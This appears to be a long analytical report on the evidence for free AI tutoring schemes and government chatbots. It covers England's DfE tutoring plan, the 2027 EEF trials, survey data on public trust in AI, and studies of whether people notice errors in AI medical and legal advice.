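A maths tutor called Goblins did somewhat better in Deer Valley, Arizona, where schools offered it to 6,000 middle schoolers in 2025–26. Barshay reports that half used it for at least two problems a week, and that those pupils scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The more frequent users may have been more motivated. Jing Liu, who led the research, suspects that pupils liked talking aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which could also speak Spanish and six other languages. Teachers also chose which problems to set. But only 6% of pupils used Goblins for half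 an hour a week, another example of the five-percent problem.

Adding a human tutor doesn't necessarily help pupils learn more from an AI tutor. A Stanford-led team gave 355 American primary pupils an AI tutor for literacy, either alone or with a human tutor, according to The 74's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors*. The human support increased use of the AI but didn't raise achievement. Oreopoulos and Low note that pupils used the AI for only minutes a week, even though they had time set aside for it.

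This also limits what the national chatbot deals for schools can achieve, since a pupil with an activated account won't necessarily use it to learn.

### England's plan

England has the most ambitious public plan for AI tutoring aimed at poorer pupils. The Department for Education (DfE) said it would trial AI tutoring tools in schools in 2026, and that within two years the scheme could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in Years 9 and 10, aged 13 to 15 (Kenney (2026), in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*). The scheme aims to give these pupils some of the advantage that other families buy from private tutors.

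In 2025, 47% of disadvantaged pupils reached the expected standard in reading, writing and maths at the end of primary school, compared with 69% of other pupils, according to *DFE Backs AI Tutoring To Close The Attainment Gap*, a guide to the plan by the tutoring company Third Space Learning. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the gap is about 0.57 standard deviations. A gain of 0.08 standard deviations, as in Tennessee, would close about a seventh of it, and a gain of 0.3 would close about half. Both estimates assume that only disadvantaged pupils benefit, which is doubtful because anyone can open a chatbot at home.

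Evidence is mixed on whether disadvantaged pupils would gain more than others. A trial of Maths-Whizz, a tutoring program for primary schools, involved 10,369 pupils. Those assigned to use it made one month more progress on average than those who weren't, and the difference was two months among pupils eligible for free school meals (NFER's *Evaluation of Whizz Education*). On Khan Academy, however, an hour of practice seems to help weaker pupils less than it helps stronger ones.

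In June 2026 the government chose six British companies as development partners for the tools (Computer Weekly (2026), *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners*). The department shouldn't rely on such companies' own evidence, because a pilot it funded found that most claims educational technology firms make about their products are "impossible to substantiate" (Lucas (2026), *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*).

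A week before that choice became public, tutors had called on the DfE to talk to them before the rollout. Their professional body feared that the tools would lack human oversight and put children's safety at risk. The concern is reasonable, even though tutors also stand to lose work to the tools. LearnLM's clean safety record is only mildly reassuring, because it covers 3,617 drafts and 450,000 pupils would receive far more messages than that. If each pupil received just ten, a problem that occurred once in 10,000 messages would occur about 450 times.

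On 1 December 2026, the exam board and publisher Cambridge University Press & Assessment announced a study of AI maths tutoring. It found that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition (Cambridge University Press & Assessment, *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*). The AI tool struggled to give pupils high-quality feedback, and the researchers warned that the evidence base for AI tutors was "lacking" (Tes, *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths*, 2026).

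In what appears to be a separate University of Cambridge trial, students aged 16 to 18 at one English sixth-form college worked on hard maths problems in two 20-minute rounds with Khan Academy's AI tutor, a teacher or a web search with its AI features turned off. The analysis covered 149 students' answers. Those with a teacher solved the most problems, and 5.8% of them felt stressed afterwards, compared with 19.2% of the AI group and 32% of the search group (东方财富网's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026)). The AI group reported trying harder than the teacher group in the second round. Megan Ennion, who led the study, thinks teachers are better than AI at noticing confusion and frustration. Most of the corrections LearnLM's supervisors made also addressed this weakness.

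Neither study is a decisive reason to reject free AI tutors. A pupil whose family can't afford a tutor would otherwise have none, so it is fairer to compare the AI tutor with homework alone or with whatever chatbot the pupil already uses. Human tutoring becomes the right comparison if schools cut it to make room for the AI.

### What the 2027 trials can show

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in English schools, announced three randomised trials in November 2026. They will run in spring and summer 2027.

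| Who runs it | Pupils | Comparison | Test | Schools (up to) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verian | Year 9, maths homework | Gemini's guided mode or usual homework support, for six weeks | In-class maths assessment | 51 |
| Behavioural Insights Team | Year 10, science revision | Guided mode, standard mode or no AI | Unaided, one to two weeks later | 63 |
| University of Leeds and partners | Year 9, biology | AI tools or no AI | Learning and retention, about three weeks later | 20 |

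The homework trial is closest to the promise in England's plan, because it can show whether a hint-giving chatbot improves on what pupils do now, which for many already includes using AI. The foundation cites a survey in which two-thirds of 13- to 18-year-olds used AI to support their literacy and learning. If the guided mode makes no difference, the researchers will need usage records like those from Tennessee to tell whether it didn't teach well or pupils didn't use it.

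The science trial uses newer chatbots to repeat the Turkish study's comparison between giving pupils answers and giving them hints. It also tests pupils a week or two later, which the Turkish study didn't do. But it covers a single revision session, so it can't show what happens once the novelty wears off. Small trials have already found that pupils write better extended answers after using Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, than after ordinary revision (*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026)). However, Medly paid for the evaluation, some pupils dropped out and the follow-up was short.

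The biology trial will also examine whether pupils can judge when to hand a task to AI. This matters because guided modes in ordinary chatbots are optional, so pupils can always get the answer directly instead.

The two trials that name their products use ones from Google and Microsoft, so they won't directly test what the six British companies build. Their results also can't arrive before mid-2027, well into the two years the DfE has set for reaching pupils. The department could still make expansion depend on the results.

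### What teachers and parents think

These trials mainly measured scores and usage, and collected little data on trust. The 17 tutors who supervised LearnLM rated their comfort with AI tools at 3.4 out of 5 before the trial and 3.9 after it. The group was small and the rise modest, but the tutors' opinion was better informed than most because they had read the AI's drafts and corrected the bad ones. In Arizona, some teachers gave Goblins to their whole class and others didn't use it. Some of those who skipped it may have distrusted it or had no time.

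The trials provide almost no evidence about parents' trust. Parents have less information than teachers for judging whether a chatbot helps, since they mostly see homework and marks. The Turkish trial shows that a chatbot can improve that kind of work while the pupil learns less, so a parent could come to trust it because of scores it had inflated.

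## Does a useful service change what people think of AI?

People say they trust AI more right after reading about its successes, or after seeing a chatbot on a government website. Nobody seems to have tested whether using a free service for months in ordinary life has the same effect.

### Sixty-five good examples

In September 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 1,522 American adults about AI and showed them 65 real examples of it doing something useful. Scribner reported that the share who trusted AI rose from 41% to 55%.

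The poll's margin of error was 3 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain a 14-point rise. But the design makes it hard to say what caused the rise. All the examples were positive, and 65 well-chosen failures might have lowered trust just as much. Scribner mentions no comparison group that read about something else. Respondents who had just read 65 positive examples could also guess which answer the pollster wanted. The second measurement came right after the examples, so it can't show whether the effect lasted a week. The survey of visitors to the atomic exhibition in Tokyo had the same weakness.

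Reading about a service also differs from using it, because readers see only successes someone else picked, while users get some wrong answers and may lose money by acting on them.

The five most persuasive examples scored between 54% and 56%. These figures seem to be the share of people who said the example made them trust AI more, not the amount by which trust rose. One example was a Mayo Clinic tool that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis, and another was a Veterans Affairs tool that flagged more than 130,000 veterans at risk. The other three detected fraud, forecast extreme weather and warned hospital staff of sepsis. None was a chatbot or tutor that the public uses directly, so the poll is better evidence that publicising medical AI builds trust than that giving people free advice does.

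Even the starting level of public trust in AI is uncertain. MediaPost's *AI Has A Trust Problem* cites an earlier Morning Consult report in which nearly two-thirds of Americans distrusted AI and 36% didn't trust it at all.

### A chatbot on a government page

The closest thing to a test of real use is a randomised trial from November 2023. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, asked about 5,000 UK adults to answer questions using government web pages. They had to imagine that their landlord was raising the rent by 35% in the middle of a fixed-term tenancy, and that a child was constipated. One group saw the ordinary pages. Four other groups saw the same pages with a chatbot, which came in four designs and answered from the page. BIT's *AI chatbots in public services* (2024) gives these results:

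| | No chatbot | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that AI is trustworthy | 46% | 53–59% |
| Wanted government to use AI for problems like these | 63% | 72–77% |
| Found the information trustworthy | 92% | 89–92% |
| Did not find the task challenging | 62% | 64–69% |

People were randomly assigned to see a chatbot or not, so the chatbot very likely raised trust in AI. But it didn't do so by helping people answer the questions, since the groups with a chatbot scored slightly lower than the group without one. Only 40% of the people who could message the chatbot did, and BIT found that trust was higher among people with access whether or not they used it.

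BIT suggests that people trusted the chatbot because it appeared on a government website, or because they expected it to make life easier. Either reason would fit the results better than good performance would. The result is mixed for backers of free services, because trust rose quickly but the chatbot left people slightly worse informed.

Warning people about the limits of AI advice made no difference to their trust in AI either. One chatbot opened with such a warning, and 59% of the people who saw it called AI trustworthy, the same share as among those who saw a similar chatbot without the warning.

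The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. BIT's article about the trial reports general trust in AI at 56% without a chatbot and 63% with one, a smaller gap than most of those in BIT's slides. Participants who messaged the chatbot answered more accurately than those who didn't, but they may already have been more careful. All participants were solving an imaginary problem and gave their opinions minutes later, at a time when a chatbot on a government page was a novelty.

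### What people expect when governments use AI

Most people start out doubtful. In its 2025 survey, published in 2026, the OECD asked how confident people were that government agencies would achieve six things with AI:

| Expected result | Confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | 37% |
| Fair treatment | 35% |
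| Openness about how government uses AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal data | 32% |

On average, 35% of people weren't confident of any of the six. The OECD calls this group very sceptical, but some of them may just be unsure, since "confident" meant a score of at least 6 out of 10 and someone who answered 5 every time would be included. Neutral and "don't know" answers were up to a quarter of responses. People without a firm opinion may be more easily swayed by a service, whether it is good or bad.

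Scepticism is more common among older and less educated people. It rises from 24% of those aged 18 to 29 to 41% of those aged 50 and over, and from 28% of highly educated people to 42% of those with the least education. Women are more sceptical than men (38% compared with 31%).

People who know more about AI are more hopeful. About three in ten of those who said they could explain AI to someone else were confident of at least five of the six results, compared with about one in ten of those who didn't know the term. When the OECD compared otherwise similar people, those who said they could explain AI were still confident of 0.74 more results out of six, whereas having a higher education added only 0.12. Much of the education gap therefore probably reflects other differences, including knowledge of AI.

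This doesn't show that teaching people about AI would make them hopeful. People who like AI have more reason to learn about it, and those who say they could explain it may just be confident in general. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities by surveying each person only once.

Trust in AI is also different from trust in the government that uses it. Individuals who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its AI, but countries with high trust are not more hopeful than others. Older people trust their national government slightly more than younger people do, yet they are far more sceptical of its AI. While 52% of people think public agencies would use their data only for legitimate purposes, just 32% expect agencies to keep it safe when they use AI. The two questions are not identical, but the 20-point gap suggests that a government can't rely on its general reputation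 to win trust in its AI.

In Estonia and Iceland, more than 40% of people were very sceptical. Both countries have arranged free AI for their schools, but Estonia's programme began only in September 2025, so the survey is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of such schemes' effects.

When trust in a government carries over to AI, it may not extend to AI in general. Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in China who had used both Chinese and foreign AI. Those who trusted institutions more felt more attached to DeepSeek, the Chinese model, relative to ChatGPT. The respondents were mostly young and skilled with technology, and the survey can't show which attitude came first. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a state-backed chatbot might gain trust without doing much to raise trust in its foreign competitors.

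British opinion is similarly cautious. In a 2025 poll of 2,050 adults for Nesta, 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% said AI was dangerous and shouldn't be used there at all. Only 29% wanted the public sector to adopt it widely. Support ranged from 38% for the NHS to 28% for policing and defence. In the BIT trial, 63% of people who had seen no chatbot wanted government to use AI for problems like a rent dispute. A specific, modest use seems to attract more support than "AI in the public sector", though the poll and the trial were also two years apart and used different samples.

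### More use and more worry

In the United States, opinion of AI hasn't improved as more people have used it, as it should have if useful experience made people warm to it. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, though a change in the question's wording may account for some of the rise (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, Pew Research Center, 2026). When Pew asked in June 2026 whether the growth of AI in daily life made people more concerned or more excited, 52% were more concerned and 9% more excited (McClain and Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, August 2026).

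| More concerned than excited | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

Most of the overall increase in concern came between 2022 and 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared. The total has barely changed since then, but only because concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64.

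Other surveys found that opinion of AI was becoming more negative. Gallup (2026) reported that American attitudes had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. In Britain, the share who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026 (Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026)).

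The fall in trust may be mainly a problem of English-speaking countries. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report*, Morning Consult's review of its own tracking data, found trust stable or rising in most other countries. If using AI made people worry, trust should be falling there too, so local causes such as news coverage or fear for jobs look more likely.

### Can people find AI useful and still distrust it?

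One possible explanation is that the people who use AI are not the ones who worry about it. Britain offers some evidence for this. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, 56% of people there who have never used AI see it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who use it every week. But people who already liked AI were more likely to start using it.

A rough calculation suggests that starting to use AI doesn't close that gap. Chatbot use in the United States rose by 16 points between 2024 and 2026. If each new user became 30 points less likely to worry, as the British gap might suggest, national concern should have fallen by about 5 points (0.16 × 30). Instead, Pew's figure rose from 51% to 52%. These figures show no sign of a benefit, although the countries and questions differ, and bad news could have cancelled out a real one.

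This explanation fits young Americans even less well, because they use chatbots more than older people but are more pessimistic about AI. In Pew's February survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

More plausibly, people are judging different things when they rate their own chatbot use and AI's effect on society. In the same survey, 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Since only 49% of adults use chatbots, about six in ten users feel more productive. But when Pew asked about AI's effect on society, 40% expected harm and 16% expected benefit. That question covers employers, governments and technology companies as well as the chatbot on someone's phone, and about six in ten Americans lack confidence that American companies will develop and use AI responsibly.

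Gallup's results on schoolwork show the same split. The share of Americans who thought AI did better than people at helping students with homework rose from 26% to 29% in a year when Americans' overall opinion of AI worsened. Homework help was the only task for which this share rose.

A student can therefore get real help from a free AI tutor and also fear, without contradiction, that AI will take the job she is studying for. The share of Americans under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. A better tutor gives her no reason to change her mind about jobs, and may worry her more by showing her what AI can do.

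Doubt doesn't always make people careful, either. More than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer without checking it in the previous week, according to a poll of 1,501 adults in Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Nor does proof that AI works well make most people want to rely on it alone. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans how they would want their medical scans read if AI were proven more accurate than a person. Only 3% chose AI alone, while 81% wanted both. That is reasonable when a second reader costs the patient nothing, but it suggests that people more readily accept a tool that performs well alongside a human than in place of one.

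### Telling people that a chatbot is good

A government could also try to build trust in its chatbot by explaining it to people. In several experiments on people who hadn't used the chatbot, this had small effects.

Aoki (2020) ran an online experiment in Japan on public trust in answers from chatbots that governments might introduce. People trusted a chatbot moderately less on parental support than on sorting household waste. Telling them that the chatbot would give quicker or more consistent answers raised trust slightly. Since an announcement costs almost nothing, even a small gain may be worthwhile. But the subject affected trust more than the message did, which is a difficulty for services that deal with health, law and benefits.

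Assurances about ethics seem to change opinions even less. In two survey experiments reported in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest told some people that a government AI project met certain standards, such as obeying the law, avoiding harm or keeping a human in charge. This general information had little effect on opinions. People may find such statements too abstract to matter, or may not believe them, since someone who doubts the government has no obvious reason to believe what it says about its own ethics.

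*When citizens meet the chatbot* (Alishani and Homburg, 2025) described imaginary encounters with government chatbots to people in Estonia and asked whether they would use the chatbots. People who thought the chatbot useful, or who trusted technology, were more willing. Neither trust in government nor the amount of information made a difference. Privacy concerns mattered only when the chatbot would provide a service instead of just information. This is another reason to expect the public to be harder to persuade when chatbots start filling in forms.

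These experiments measured first impressions and intentions. They help predict who will try a chatbot, but they can't show what people will think after it has answered 20 of their questions.

### Trust before and after use

Very few studies have asked the same people about their trust before and after they used AI. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) appears to be one of them. Its 60 participants rated their trust in automation in general at 3.57 out of 5, then used a chatbot and rated their trust in it at 3.85. The paper takes this as a sign that using the chatbot increased trust, but the two ratings measure trust in different things. Someone can trust a particular chatbot more than automation in general without having come to trust either one more.

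Trust in AI's advice can also fall while opinions of AI improve. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (2026) reports this result among young adults of colour who took part in a workshop on designing AI for mental health support. Their trust in chatbots' information and advice fell from 3.33 to 2.92 out of 5, while their general attitude to AI rose from 3.23 to 3.59. Designing an AI tool is an unusual way to encounter one, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Still, the combination makes sense, because people who have examined a chatbot closely may see more uses for it and more reasons to check what it tells them. The fall in trust would be a failure for a campaign to raise trust, but the participants' trust may have become better calibrated.

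Discussion can raise trust as well. In May and June 2025, Nesta held three-and-a-half-hour sessions with 144 people about Consult, an AI tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations. Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that the share who trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly rose from 34% to 45%, a net gain of about 16 people. Participants had watched balanced videos and argued about the risks, so the result is more impressive than a rise after 65 pieces of good news. But nobody in the sessions had used Consult to get help with anything, and Nesta describes no comparison group.

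Participants also worried much less about Consult than about AI tools in general. They liked that it did a limited job and that officials made the decisions. A tool that sorts survey responses can easily meet these conditions, but a general chatbot doesn't meet either of them.

No published study seems to have measured ordinary people's trust in AI before and after they used a free service for their own problems. The teams that run these services could most easily measure this, and GDS already has unpublished figures on trust in GOV.UK Chat.

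### A trial that could settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly offer a free service to some people and not to others, then ask both groups about AI several months later. The number of people it needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose 41% of people without the service trust AI, as in the Morning Consult poll before the examples, and the service raises this to 44%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number needed in each group is then about

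n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares who trust AI without and with the service, and 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% standards. With 0.41 and 0.44, this gives about 4,250 people per group.

If the service had as large an effect as the 65 examples, a trial with about 200 people per group would be enough to detect it. Any government with a chatbot could afford that trial and quickly learn whether a gain of 14 points is realistic.

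Low use means the trial needs many more people. If only half of the people offered the service use it, and the rest don't change their minds, a 3-point rise among users becomes a 1.5-point rise across the group. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, to about 17,000 per group. With uptake like Malta's 5.6%, each group would need more than a million people, which is more than Malta's population.

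The practical solution is to randomise among people who have already asked for the service. Malaysia is giving away AI subscriptions in batches of 100,000. If a batch had more applicants than subscriptions, the government could choose recipients by lottery and survey everyone who applied. A government that plans to serve everyone could make a random half of its applicants wait six months. The results would apply only to people who wanted the service, but the service would have to work through those people anyway.

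Researchers could recruit fewer people still by also asking everyone about trust at the start. If people's first answers correlated at 0.6 with their later ones, the trial would need only about 64% as many people (1 − 0.6²), or roughly 2,700 per group. But if three in ten people skipped the final survey, the researchers would have to recruit about 3,900 per group, and they would need to check whether unhappy users were more likely to skip it.

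The survey should ask separately about trust in the service, the organisation behind it, and unrelated uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. If trust rose only in the service, the service might still be a success, but it would not have built the wider trust in AI that its backers hoped for. The trial should also include a group that gets equally good help without AI, for instance from a phone line, because a rise in trust might just reflect gratitude for the help.

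Finally, the researchers should check a sample of the answers people received. If trust rose as much among people who got wrong answers as among those who got right ones, the service would be producing overtrust.

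## Do people notice errors, and what do errors do to trust?

People usually can't tell when an AI system has given them bad medical or legal advice, so most errors don't reduce their trust. They rely on the system less if they learn the right answer soon afterwards, but users of public services seldom do. Mistakes often come to light only when a claim is refused or a journalist or auditor finds them.

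### Can people tell good advice from bad?

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an American telemedicine site, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI's answers highly accurate and the other 44% less accurate. Then 96 members of the public each read ten questions, each with one answer, and judged the answers without knowing whether a doctor or the AI had written them.

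| | Doctor | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers rated the AI's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers on every measure. They rated the AI's better answers slightly higher than its worse ones, so they may have sensed some difference in quality, but the gap was too small to help anyone decide which advice to follow. In a separate test, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

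GPT-3 is long out of date, and current models give bad medical answers much less often, but people may be no better at recognising one. The study's grading is a bigger weakness. The four physicians knew they were marking an AI's work, and when six others marked the same answers without knowing the source, they rated the AI and the doctors about equally. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been better than their label. The doctors' answers were also a weak standard for comparison, since they averaged 47 words and some were carelessly typed.

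People seem to judge legal advice similarly. In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues showed 100 people in Britain 18 legal problems, half with advice from a lawyer and half with advice from ChatGPT. Participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9. Those who didn't know the source gave ChatGPT 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. Those who did know rated the two about equally, at 7.42 and 7.30. In a second experiment with 78 people, participants again preferred ChatGPT's advice when they didn't know the source. In a third, participants could tell the two sources apart only slightly better than chance.

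Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was correct, so preferring ChatGPT's wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the two sources sometimes disagreed on substance. One question came from a homeowner whose council had refused permission for a coloured metal fence. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission and can be any colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas. ChatGPT treated the refusal as final and suggested complying and consulting a professional. If the lawyer was right, someone who followed ChatGPT's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build, and the answer would give them no reason to suspect this.

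ChatGPT's answers used more difficult language than the lawyers' and were shorter, averaging 124 words against 170. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality. If so, the difficult language led people to trust the advice more while making it harder to check.

### Ten questions

GOV.UK Chat answers about 90% of questions accurately, by its builders' measure. If each answer has a 10% chance of being inaccurate, and errors are independent, a person who asks ten questions has a 65% chance of getting at least one inaccurate answer (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

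Real errors are probably not independent. A chatbot that gets a tax rule wrong will give three wrong answers to someone who asks three questions about that rule. If errors cluster like this, fewer people get a bad answer, but those people get several.

Most users who get an inaccurate answer may never know. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of answers are wrong and users notice one error in five. Each answer then has a 2% chance of being both wrong and noticed, so about 18% of people who ask ten questions will notice an error (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Of every 100 such users, about 65 get at least one inaccurate answer, and 47 of those 65 don't notice any error. Those 47 have no more reason to distrust the service than the 35 who got ten accurate answers.

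Errors go unnoticed for several reasons. Many inaccurate answers are incomplete rather than false, and a reader would have to know about the omitted condition to notice that it was missing. People also tend to ask about things they don't know. Even when an answer leads to a bad result, the cause may be unclear. For example, a tenant who loses in court after following a chatbot's advice might have lost anyway.

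Whether people notice an error also depends on which way the answer was wrong. A parent who claims childcare money because a chatbot wrongly said they qualified will be refused, but one who doesn't claim because it wrongly said they didn't qualify will hear nothing to suggest a mistake. An agency that learns about mistakes mainly from complaints will therefore hear more about the first kind of error, though the second can cost a family just as much.

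Some users check more than others. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of research on such services, describes a study in which researchers planted plausible false information in a chatbot's answers and 77 people used the chatbot for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs and to start without working out what the task required. They sometimes hesitated over a false statement, then accepted it. People in the Oxford medical study by Bean and colleagues had a related problem, choosing among a chatbot's suggested conditions barely better than chance.

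### Do warnings, links and stated doubts help?

Many chatbots carry a short notice saying that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a notice with fuller explanations in an experiment with 500 American adults. Everyone saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot. One group saw only the short notice, while the others first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it.

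The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about AI risks in general. Without the cards, trust in language models was highest among the people who understood them least, and the cards narrowed that gap. But the cards didn't make people more confident about deciding when to use AI. Average confidence was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

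Lowering trust helps people who trust AI too much, but it isn't the same as calibrating their trust, because the cards would presumably have lowered trust in an excellent chatbot too. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test whether people who had read the cards were better at spotting a wrong answer. The cards made people who already knew more about AI more confident in their decisions, but made those who dislike thinking hard about problems less confident.

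The short warning may do very little. According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people who see the same warning under every answer learn to ignore it, and some may trust the system more because they take the warning as a sign of honesty. The first effect would fit the Behavioural Insights Team's trial, where a warning about AI advice made no difference to trust.

Links to sources seem more promising because they let people check a particular answer. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two online experiments in which people judged a chatbot's statements about data, some with links to the underlying analysis. The links tended to make correct statements look more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. In an earlier study with general knowledge questions, summarised in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026),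 sources also made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

A link can also reassure people who never open it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that citations can increase trust even when the source does little to support the answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people which of two answers they trusted more, and their choices didn't always match the quality of the answers. Showing sources raised trust most on factual and technical questions, which make up most of what people ask a government chatbot. A link is therefore most useful when the cited page states the rule clearly and near the top, so people can check it in a few seconds.

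Developers can also have the model show how sure it is. According to research summarised in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, this can bring users' trust closer to the model's real accuracy without improving their decisions. Suppose a chatbot labels 100 answers "80% sure" and gets 80 right. A user who reads the label correctly knows that about 20 are wrong but not which ones, so they can only accept all 100 or check all 100.

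Chatbots that show their uncertainty may discourage people from checking answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which 192 people answered difficult medical questions with help from a chatbot that marked its uncertainty about the whole answer, each step of its reasoning or single words. People who saw uncertainty marked on the reasoning steps did fewer web searches and opened fewer links. They may have taken the marks as a sign that the checking had already been done. For a benefits question, telling people to confirm the income limit on the linked page might work better than showing a confidence percentage.

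### What changes when people learn the right answer

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on how people respond to errors. In the main experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that on the first four questions it was always right for some participants, right half the time for others and always wrong for the rest. They used the fifth question to measure how much participants still went along with it.

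Its record mattered only if participants learned the correct answer after each conversation:

| Share who accepted the assistant's answer | Assistant had been right | Assistant had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants didn't learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who weren't given the correct answers were no less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong every time. They had had four short conversations with it about questions they felt confident about, but didn't work out that it was unreliable.

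Even people who knew about the errors didn't always act on them. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answers as they went along. Those with the always-wrong assistant rated it as frequently incorrect, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for the always-right one. But 61% of them still accepted its answer to the fifth question, which they felt unsure about. People who don't know the answer and have nobody else to ask may follow an adviser they distrust, and many users of free legal or medical chatbots are in that position.

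This study's results might be too pessimistic, because its assistants were trying to persuade people, which a benefits chatbot shouldn't do, and nothing important depended on the answers. On the other hand, participants who got feedback got it within minutes, while a pensioner given wrong tax advice in May may not get the bill until the following year.

### Is trust easier to lose than to gain?

In 1993 the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, and called this the asymmetry principle. He gave four reasons. Bad events, such as an accident or a lie, are definite and easy to notice, while good performance often means that nothing happens. People also give bad events more weight. They find bad news more believable than good news. Finally, people who distrust something avoid it, so they miss the good experiences that might change their minds.

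Slovic asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news stories about a local nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. The bad stories had much stronger effects than the good ones. The only story that strongly raised trust described an advisory board of local people with the power to shut the plant.

If this applies to chatbots, a service has to give many good answers to make up for each error that users notice. Suppose each noticed error lowers trust by 20 units and each answer that seems good raises it by one. A service that is 90% accurate gives 10 wrong answers in every 100. If users noticed all 10, trust would fall by 200 units and rise by 90, a net loss of 110. If they noticed only two, the other 98 answers would seem good, so trust would fall by 40 and rise by 98, a net gain of 58. Even if noticed errors affect trust this much more than good answers do, a service could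 gain trust that it would lose if its users knew how often it was wrong.

Later research suggests that the asymmetry depends on what people already think. In 2004, Poortinga and Pidgeon asked 396 people in Britain how various events would affect their trust over genetically modified food. Bad events had more effect on average, but people with strong opinions mostly interpreted the events to fit those opinions. The asymmetry was clearest among people in the middle. An error by a government chatbot might therefore do the most damage among the undecided, while leaving enthusiasts unmoved and confirming what opponents already believed. The undecided could be a large group, since many people had no firm opinion when the OECD asked about government AI.

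In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants relied heavily on the AI from the start and cut back when they saw it fail. With an assistant that was right half the time, the share accepting its answer when it disagreed with them fell from 77% on the first question to 54% on the fourth. This drop after two mistakes was deserved, and if anything too small, because an adviser that is right half the time on two-choice questions is no better than a coin toss.

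### Giving up on algorithms

People can also overreact to errors. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants forecast things such as how well applicants would do on a business degree. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts, including its mistakes. All then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

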